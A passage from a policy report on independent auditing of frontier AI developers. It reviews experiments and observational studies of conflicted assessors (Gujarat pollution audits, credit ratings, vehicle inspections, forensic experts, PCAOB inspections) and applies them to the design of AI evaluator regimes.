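Insurance against cyberattacks is probably the closest test of whether insurers can improve the security of a fast-changing technology. In a 2021 report for the Royal United Services Institute, Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan concluded that it had done less for security than policymakers and businesses might hope. Insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses, and many began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). This fits Weil's argument, since insurers acted once poor security was costing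 them money. It also suggests that insurers may learn only after many expensive claims, which is a serious drawback if those claims come from AI catastrophes.

Insurers would also learn less from accidents if developers' lawyers controlled the investigations, as lawyers often do after data breaches. An AI insurer could make access to the findings a condition of cover, but the developer would worry about having to show the same findings to a claimant.

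Some insurers already cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and cyber insurers have extended cover to security failures that AI causes, according to Weil. Others are trying to avoid them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

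These positions are compatible, because an insurer may exclude AI from an ordinary policy in order to sell separate cover at a price that reflects the risk. But most existing policies are for businesses that use AI, and they cover far smaller losses than the ones frontier laws address. Weil doubts that developers will voluntarily buy cover for harm they could never pay for themselves. If the law required such cover and no insurer would sell enough of it, the government would have to stop the developer from operating, lower the requirement or take on part of the risk itself.

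## Experiments on who selects and pays the assessor

In the model above, a company that picks its own evaluator will often get a lenient one, and random assignment and repeat measurements can prevent this. Four economists tested much the same idea on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to file a yearly audit with the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and sample air and water. The rules had safeguards that the Illinois act lacks. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

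These safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit and could buy one for as little as $200. Since a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

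#### What the economists changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the economists put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of honest work.
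- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they had no reason to please the plants. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which let the economists compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

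#### The effect on reports

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% belonged. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, presumably because it was cheaper to invent a passing figure than to take a measurement.

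Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

The improvement came from firms changing how they reported, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. When the economists compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. (This comparison is less conclusive when it uses only readings with a matching back-check, because there were far fewer of them.) A licensing agency might therefore not solve the problem by admitting only firms of good character.

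#### The effect on pollution

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

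The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most often, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

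Honest reports changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. This matters for AI because an accurate audit under the Illinois act might lead only to a $1 million penalty, much less than the cost of delaying a frontier model.

The economists tentatively estimate the extra cost of the new system at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

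#### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

Some of these reforms would probably not work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. If the regulator raised fees without checking the work, auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plants. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low would still have a reason to skip the sampling.

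The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system compared with the others. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the economists did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed that season. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a surprise back-check at one of them, probably because they realised that somebody might now check their work there too.

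#### What happened to the policy

According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, the regulator approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and cited the experiment in its revised scheme of January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants now pay a fixed price for the audit, according to J-PAL. A notice in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) shows that the regulator was still assigning auditors at random five years later.

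In August 2025 India adopted national rules for environmental auditors. The rules also select auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have previously worked as consultants, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique in Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and limited transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

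The permanent schemes may not work as well as the experiment did. The experiment lasted two years, and the researchers themselves assigned the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could fade, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

#### Could a regulator back-check an AI evaluator?

AI models are in one way easier to retest than factory emissions, which change from day to day. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator can test it months later. Back-checks should therefore catch an evaluator that skipped its tests or invented the results, as many auditors in Gujarat did.

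Smaller distortions are harder to prove. Suppose Corvid runs Halden's agent through 400 office tasks, sees six irreversible mistakes and reports only two. A back-checker runs 400 new tasks of the same kind and finds six. If the agent's true failure rate is 1.5%, two honest evaluators would differ by four or more about 30% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence against Corvid. The Gujarat experiment had many readings to average for each auditor, but a frontier AI evaluator may have only two or three clients. A regulator would therefore learn more by making the evaluator keep full logs and having someone else read them than by repeating the tests.

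The back-checkers in Gujarat also had a fixed limit to compare their readings with, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of air. Most serious AI risks have no such limit. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, a different estimate from a second IVO would not show that the first had lied.

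Back-checkers as independent as the engineering colleges may also be hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside audits of AI companies, notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

The prices in Gujarat suggest an inexpensive check that would work for AI. If an evaluator charges less than the tests it describes would cost to run, a regulator should ask whether it ran them.

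### Does it matter who pays, or only who chooses?

The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditor and who paid. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separated the two in a laboratory game about factories' working practices. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported the firm as one or the other. Firms gained from a good report, and a non-profit organisation lost money if the report was wrong.

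In one version of the game, firms paid the auditors, and some firms could also choose between two auditors after seeing their past reports. In another, firms paid but the computer matched them with auditors at random. In the third, firms neither paid nor chose their auditors. The fee was always the same, whatever the result. The table gives the share of favourable reports.

| Arrangement | First study (100 auditors) | Second study (90 auditors) |
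|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses and pays | 74% | 69% |
| Firm only pays | 60% | 64% |
| Firm does neither | 64% | 62% |

Letting firms choose their auditors made the auditors more lenient, but payment alone did not. The overall differences in the second study are small enough to be due to chance. They were much larger when the evidence pointed to a bad firm, where auditors gave a favourable report 42% of the time if firms could choose them and about 20% of the time otherwise.

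Firms that could choose their auditors tended to favour lenient ones, much as the theory predicts. Pensamiento and Valdés report that auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time got the better match in 65% of later rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

The better match saved an auditor 50 tokens in the first study, so a lenient record was worth up to 25 tokens on average. A false report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token fine, an expected loss of 1.25 tokens. A purely selfish auditor would therefore have approved every firm, yet a quarter of the reports were unfavourable. Conscience clearly influenced some reports, even among participants who were about 20 years old and playing for small sums. The second study halved the saving from a better match, and auditors became more willing to report bad firms.

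The Illinois act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result but lets the developer choose the auditor, which is close to the arrangement that produced the most leniency in the game. The easiest improvement might be to let developers keep paying but have someone else choose the auditor, as Gujarat now does. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends the same for AI.

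However, the game may understate the influence of payment. The researchers formed new groups in every round, so no auditor depended on one firm for most of its income. A real developer could also delay payment or dispute the bill.

Other experiments have let someone other than the company's managers choose the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, created laboratory markets in which either managers or investors hired and fired the auditor. Auditors broke the independence rules less often when investors did so. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?*, a questionnaire experiment with 81 Chinese auditors, found that auditors were also more independent when a regulator designated them.

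Investors are a less promising choice for AI. They want accurate accounts because they lose money if a company is worth less than it claims, but harm to outsiders may cost them nothing. An insurer that must pay for that harm is more like the investors in Mayhew and Pike's markets, which gives some support to Weil's plan.

### Auditors who believe their own reports

So far the problem has been auditors who knowingly misreport. An evaluator may also come to believe what its client wants to be true.

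*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors from one Big Four firm judged five difficult accounting cases. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company group approved the company's accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the investor group.

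The difference is modest, but nobody was really paying the auditors to take a side, and the consent form had told them the study was about independence and bias. Working out their own answer before judging the company's made no difference.

The researchers then ran a game with 112 volunteers in groups of four. A buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a confidential estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it was close to $14 million, the estimate of a panel of experts.

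The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers had a flat fee, some shared in the client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client, but these arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. Another 112 volunteers played a version in which every adviser had a flat fee, and the averages were $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers' advisers. How well the advisers knew their clients made no significant difference.

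The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the first game, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Disclosure warns the reader, but this result is a reason not to rely on it too heavily, because evaluators can't correct for a bias they think is tiny.

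This result calls for some caution because three dollars is a weak incentive and the volunteers were mostly in their twenties, with no professional reputation to protect. The advisers had also read their clients' valuations first and may have stayed close to them, although the effect of the role remained when the researchers adjusted for those valuations. An AI evaluator would often be in a similar position to the advisers, since it usually reads the developer's own account of a model's safety.

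Pensamiento and Valdés found almost the opposite. Their auditors were no more likely to believe a firm was good when it had chosen them. They seem to have felt they owed the firm a favour, and those who reported a sense of obligation were the most lenient.

The two results may be compatible. The auditors in the factory game saw fairly simple evidence and had never advised the firm, while the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment had spent the session on one side of a negotiation and had to value a company from a packet of information. If this explanation is right, back-checks and penalties would work best where an evaluator reports test scores. They would do less where it has to judge how dangerous a model is, because an evaluator that sincerely believes its report doesn't think it is lying and so doesn't fear being caught. It would then be more important to keep evaluators from taking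 the developer's side, for example by stopping Corvid from helping to write the safety framework it will later audit.

### Experts for the prosecution and the defence

After the flood, Halden and the bookshop's owner would probably each hire an expert to review Corvid's test results. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports the closest experiment to this situation.

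The researchers recruited experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering them a free two-day workshop if they agreed to do paid consulting work. All 108 experts in the study reviewed the same files on four real sex offenders and scored how dangerous each one was. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

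Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a typical prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts.

Experts in real trials may disagree because lawyers usually choose those whose views suit the case. This experiment ruled out that explanation by assigning experts to sides. Believing that one side had hired them was enough to shift their scores. The gap between sides could easily be wider in real cases, where lawyers also choose the experts.

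The bias was much larger when experts used a scoring method that required them to judge traits, such as a lack of remorse, than when they used one that mostly counts facts, such as an offender's age and previous convictions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

AI evaluators make both kinds of judgement. Counting the six irreversible mistakes left Corvid little room for opinion, but it also had to decide whether the last two were "minor". A regulator could reduce this discretion by defining a serious mistake before testing begins. Evaluators would still decide what to test, which is how the heating controls were missed.

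The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways, which have opposite implications. Forensic experts know they are in a contest and may expect the other side's expert to correct any exaggeration. An evaluator testing an AI system before release has no opponent, so it may feel more responsible for being fair. But a court at least hears from both experts, while Halden's landlord saw only the report that Halden had paid for.

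### Has anyone tested AI evaluators?

No experiment seems to have tested yet how conflicts of interest affect people who evaluate AI. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* listed this among the subjects that need research, along with the effects of political and ideological loyalties, which are harder to detect than financial interests.

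Researchers could adapt the forensic experiment fairly cheaply. They could pay AI evaluators to read the same records of an agent's behaviour and rate how serious each mistake was. Beforehand, they would tell some evaluators that the developer had hired them and others that an insurer had. If the bias were as large as the biggest effect among the forensic experts, about 23 people in each group would probably be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 90 in each group, which may be hard to recruit from such a small profession.

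A test of back-checks would be harder to arrange, because a regulator would have to assign evaluators to real developers at random. The Gujarat experiment included 473 plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are perhaps ten frontier developers, so even a large effect could be impossible to distinguish from chance. Many more companies sell simpler AI systems, such as hiring software, so a state could try random assignment with them first.

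## Observational studies of assessors paid by those they assess

Several industries outside AI have changed how they pay or supervise assessors, and economists have compared the results using data from thousands of real ratings, inspections and audits. The changes were not assigned at random, so other factors may explain the results.

### Does it matter who pays?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Agencies sold ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began to charge the companies that issue bonds. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let investors share ratings without paying. An AI evaluator that tried to sell its reports to a developer's customers would have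 much the same problem.

The two largest credit rating agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

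The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's upfront fee in 2008 was at most 0.0425% of the bond's value for most companies, less than half of what such a rise would save in one year.

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain the result. S&P also raised its ratings only where it probably earned higher fees or where the issuer had more to gain. But the result comes from one company's switch, and US regulators began relying more on ratings at about the same time. Higher ratings are also not necessarily worse. S&P may have been too strict before, and a company that pays an agency may share confidential information with it.

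Jiang and colleagues interpret the rise in ratings as a sign that issuers had gained bargaining power. In Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory game, payment alone did not make auditors lenient. The two results are compatible because an issuer that pays an agency can also threaten to stop paying it.

Making investors pay creates a different bias. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tends to upgrade bonds that offer higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they benefit when a high-yield bond gets a generous rating. Weil's plan to let insurers arrange AI assessments could create a similar problem. An insurer normally wants the truth about a developer, but it might prefer a lenient report if regulators used it to set the insurer's capital requirement.

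An assessor's ratings can also favour companies in which its owners invest. Two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two had important stakes. The gap was wider when the stake was larger or had been held longer. The Illinois act stops a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but it does not clearly cover an investor that owns part of both.

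### Does competition among assessors help?

#### A third rating agency

Moody's and S&P dominated bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers from 1997. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. That share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and early 2000s, its average rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport.

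Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, responded. Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies with low (speculative) ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good (investment-grade) ones. Where Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

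It is hard to explain this by issuers shopping for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. In the model of Corvid's incentives, this would be a fall in *W*, the wealth that an evaluator risks by lying.

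Accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch expanded, and Fitch's growth did not follow an industry's borrowing or profits. These findings suggest that Fitch did not expand mainly where default was already hard to predict. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the relationship and attributed it to unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies' ratings in which a second agency improved the information.

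#### Vehicle inspections

The evidence from vehicle inspections is more convincing. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by the state, so they can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. A loyal customer may later pay for repairs. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

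Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%. This small effect is equivalent to passing about one in every hundred cars that should fail. New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had neighbours, which suggests that competition for customers was responsible. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect, since garages choose where to open.

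A study of Chile suggests why the effect in New York was so small. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) compared the same cars at the same stations before and after the government brought another inspection company into each of 13 local markets. They used data on more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles.

The pass rate at existing stations rose by about ten percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars as before. Stations became more lenient about six months before the new company opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes.

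Most of the change happened when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors made little difference. In New York, most garages probably already had rivals, even if none was within 0.2 miles. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where about ten companies compete, they also found almost no effect.

The leniency seems to have increased air pollution. Fine-particle levels rose by about 20% in places that gained a competing station, although this estimate is imprecise and comes from only seven markets, and the effect fades after two years. The researchers found no clear effect on road accidents. A driver may repair faulty brakes even if the car passes, but has little personal reason to repair a dirty exhaust. AI developers likewise want to fix faults that annoy customers but may care less about harm to strangers.

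Thirteen markets is a small sample, and the estimates are smaller and less certain without an adjustment for each station's own trend. However, the comparison is stronger than the one in New York because the companies in Chile couldn't choose when and where to open. The government decided this through public tenders.

Chilean officials already supervise the stations closely. They make unannounced visits every week and rotate so that they don't form long relationships with the stations. Over ten years, the government also ended three concessions because the companies issued certificates without inspecting the cars. Barahona and colleagues doubt that tougher enforcement would be enough. They recommend giving each area to a single company, chosen by tender, or assigning each driver to a station.

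Stricter standards may not help much if inspectors remain lenient. Pierce and Snyder found, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, that when one state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. That was probably too soon for their owners to have repaired them all. The auditors in Gujarat similarly reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

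### Does greater liability make assessors more accurate?

Rating agencies used to defeat most lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions, which American law protects as free speech. In July 2010, after many highly rated mortgage investments had failed, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which allowed an investor's lawsuit to go ahead if the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to punish agencies.

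Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 corporate bond rating announcements between 2006 and 2012, adjusting for differences in the companies' finances. The table shows what changed after the act. A "false warning" is a speculative rating for a bond that did not default within a year.

| Change after the act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
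|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Bond market's reaction to a downgrade | Smaller by 0.37 percentage points | Smaller by 1.08 percentage points |
| Stock market's reaction to a downgrade | Smaller by 1.21 percentage points | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

Before the act, a bond's price fell by an average of 1.02% after a downgrade. Once the act had passed, the average fall was 0.65%, which suggests that investors learned less from downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues argue that agencies had become defensive. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a good rating to a company that then fails, but hardly anyone sues over a rating that was too harsh. The effect was largest where Moody's and S&P faced little competition from Fitch and so had the most valuable reputations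 to protect.

The definition of a false warning is very demanding, because most bonds with speculative ratings survive for at least a year. More importantly, no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study could not measure whether the act had reduced this kind of over-generous rating, one of the act's main purposes. The study also left out mortgage investments, where the worst failures had occurred.

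The choice of comparison period also affects the results. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, separated the financial crisis from the years before it. Markets reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, so including it in the "before" period could make ratings look less informative afterwards. (Dimitrov and colleagues' results were similar after they adjusted for economic conditions.) Compared with the years before the crisis, downgrades became more informative for simple companies but not for complex ones, such as banks or companies with many lines of business, perhaps because investigating these properly would have cost the agencies too much. A frontier AI model is surely closer to the complex companies than to the simple ones.

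Other studies of the act also have conflicting results. Jankowitsch and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Toscano that found ratings more informative after the act. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable. Liability probably made agencies more cautious about some companies, but its effect on accuracy remains uncertain.

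Excessive caution can hurt the companies being assessed. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reported that, after the act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings. Assessors may also refuse to take part. Another provision of the act would have made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for bonds backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those bonds. This supports giving AI evaluators some protection from lawsuits, though a cap on damages might be enough to keep them in the market.

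#### Liability and financial audits

The evidence on company auditors at first seems more favourable to liability. American auditors face stricter liability for the accounts a company publishes when it first sells shares to the public than for its later annual accounts. The accounts under the stricter rules tend to report profits more conservatively.

But conservative accounts may also reflect defensive caution. Investors usually sue an auditor because profits turned out lower than reported, so an auditor who makes every client understate its profits is less likely to be sued. Researchers who treat conservative accounts as a sign of a good audit would give that auditor a high score. Auditors and rating agencies may therefore be responding to liability in a similar way.

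Some extra caution is welcome when a catastrophe is possible, but too much can cost more than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example, one model in ten had a hidden fault that would cause $100 million of expected harm. If delaying a model costs $60 million, an evaluator that delayed all ten would impose $600 million of costs to avoid $100 million of harm. Developers would also learn to ignore its warnings, as investors may have learned to discount downgrades. A regulator could reduce this problem by rewarding accuracy in both directions, as the bonus in Gujarat did.

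### Does public inspection of auditors help?

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Its inspectors visit audit firms and review a selection of their work. Foreign firms that audit SEC-registered companies are supposed to accept inspection too, but some governments have kept the inspectors out, as China did until 2022.

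Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection did better work. They more often warned that a client might go out of business, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. Countries that exclude American inspectors probably differ in other ways, such as how strict their own regulators are. Auditors may also have issued some of the extra warnings to protect themselves.

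Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. After an auditor's first inspection, its audits of these companies also improved, by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain. Similarly, in Gujarat, a surprise back-check at one plant made auditors more accurate at others.

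Investors seem to notice when auditors are inspected. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings reports after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors. By contrast, Dimitrov and colleagues found that markets responded less to credit rating downgrades after Dodd-Frank. The two industries are too different to compare directly, but inspection has an advantage over liability because an inspector can criticise careless work even when its conclusion was right, and can also criticise needless caution.

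The Illinois act does not provide for anyone to inspect AI auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would license IVOs and could order repeat assessments. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls that bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The point about records is important for Illinois because a developer there may restrict an auditor's copying and note-taking, which could leave an inspector without notes to review.

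### Do an auditor's ties and training matter?

Many Western brands send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before and when the supplier, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. Less experienced teams, less trained teams and all-male teams also reported fewer.

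*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the research, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, but those with better general education did not. If the same is true of AI, a doctorate in machine learning may be weaker evidence of a good evaluator than experience of testing models. The Illinois act requires auditors to have access to people who understand frontier model safety, but this does not guarantee that anyone on the team knows how to audit a reluctant client.

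The main weakness of the factory data is that nobody knows how many violations there were. A returning auditor may find fewer because the factory fixed the problems found on the last visit. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also be better run, and so have fewer violations.

Bond ratings offer a better test, because researchers can see which companies default. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than similar companies but defaulted no less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to mislead or pressure the agency. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

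These results support changing auditors regularly while keeping experienced people in the profession. This will be difficult for frontier AI. If only three firms can assess a model, a developer that changes evaluator every few years will soon return to one it has used before. A new evaluator also has to learn how the developer's systems work, and could miss things in its first year that the old one would have caught.

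### A market with few developers and few evaluators

An AI evaluator could depend on one client far more than most of the assessors in these studies did. A typical local market in Chile had about 40,000 vehicles to inspect, so no single driver mattered much to a station, yet stations still became lenient when drivers could go elsewhere. An IVO with two or three clients would be under much more pressure to be lenient. There is also some evidence that large clients get better treatment. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in 2012 that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage investments from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers during the boom of 2004 to 2006. They interpret this as a sign that investors suspected rating agencies of inflating ratings for their biggest customers.

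Licensing more evaluators would make it harder for developers to claim they had no alternative, but would probably not make reports stricter. In Chile, most of the damage came when a second company entered the market. If that pattern holds for AI, a market with three IVOs would already have most of the problem, and adding a fourth would not fix it or make it much worse.

Banning consulting would not be enough either. Chilean stations are not allowed to repair cars, sell parts or run any other business, so unlike the garages in New York, they had no repair work to protect and wanted only to keep their inspection customers.

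A single evaluator, chosen by public tender for a fixed period, would prevent developers from switching. In Chile, a local inspection monopoly keeps its customers however strict it is, because drivers must have their cars inspected. An AI evaluator would have this security only where assessment is compulsory, as in Illinois or under the FRONTIER Act. In the voluntary schemes in Connecticut and California, a developer that disliked the only evaluator could go without assessment. A lone evaluator would also be hard to replace if it did poor work. A very rich developer could also put pressure on it in ways that a driver can't, for example by lobbying the agency that renews its contract.

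Where assessment is compulsory, it would probably be better for a regulator to assign developers to several evaluators, as Gujarat does with its plants. The regulator could then suspend one evaluator without stopping all assessments. It would still need to check the evaluators' work. The PCAOB is a useful model because its inspectors can review a company's audit without waiting for the company to collapse.

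## Cases in which evaluators failed, and what happened to them

Large datasets show how often assessors are lenient, but they contain little information about what happens to an assessor after a disaster. That depends a good deal on whether the victims can sue the assessor, as the bookshop's owner would want to sue Corvid.

### When an outsider can sue an evaluator

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a New York rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. One of its employees had added more than $700,000 of fake sales to the ledger, and nobody at Touche properly checked the entry. Touche supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. A company called Ultramares relied on one copy, lent Stern money and lost much of it. A jury awarded Ultramares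 $187,576 against Touche.

New York's highest court set the award aside. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but he feared that a single slip might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An outsider could therefore sue for fraud but not for an honest blunder. Cardozo defined fraud broadly, to include claiming knowledge that one doesn't have, and he thought a jury could infer it from gross negligence. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

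Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which a seller of beans had hired public weighers to certify the weight for one particular buyer, who overpaid because the certificate was wrong. That buyer could sue the weighers for negligence because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform him. By this logic, Halden's landlord would have a better claim if Halden had ordered Corvid's report for that landlord than if Halden had published a summary for everyone. Many states have since allowed a somewhat wider group to sue, but an evaluator with more readers may still, oddly, owe them less care.

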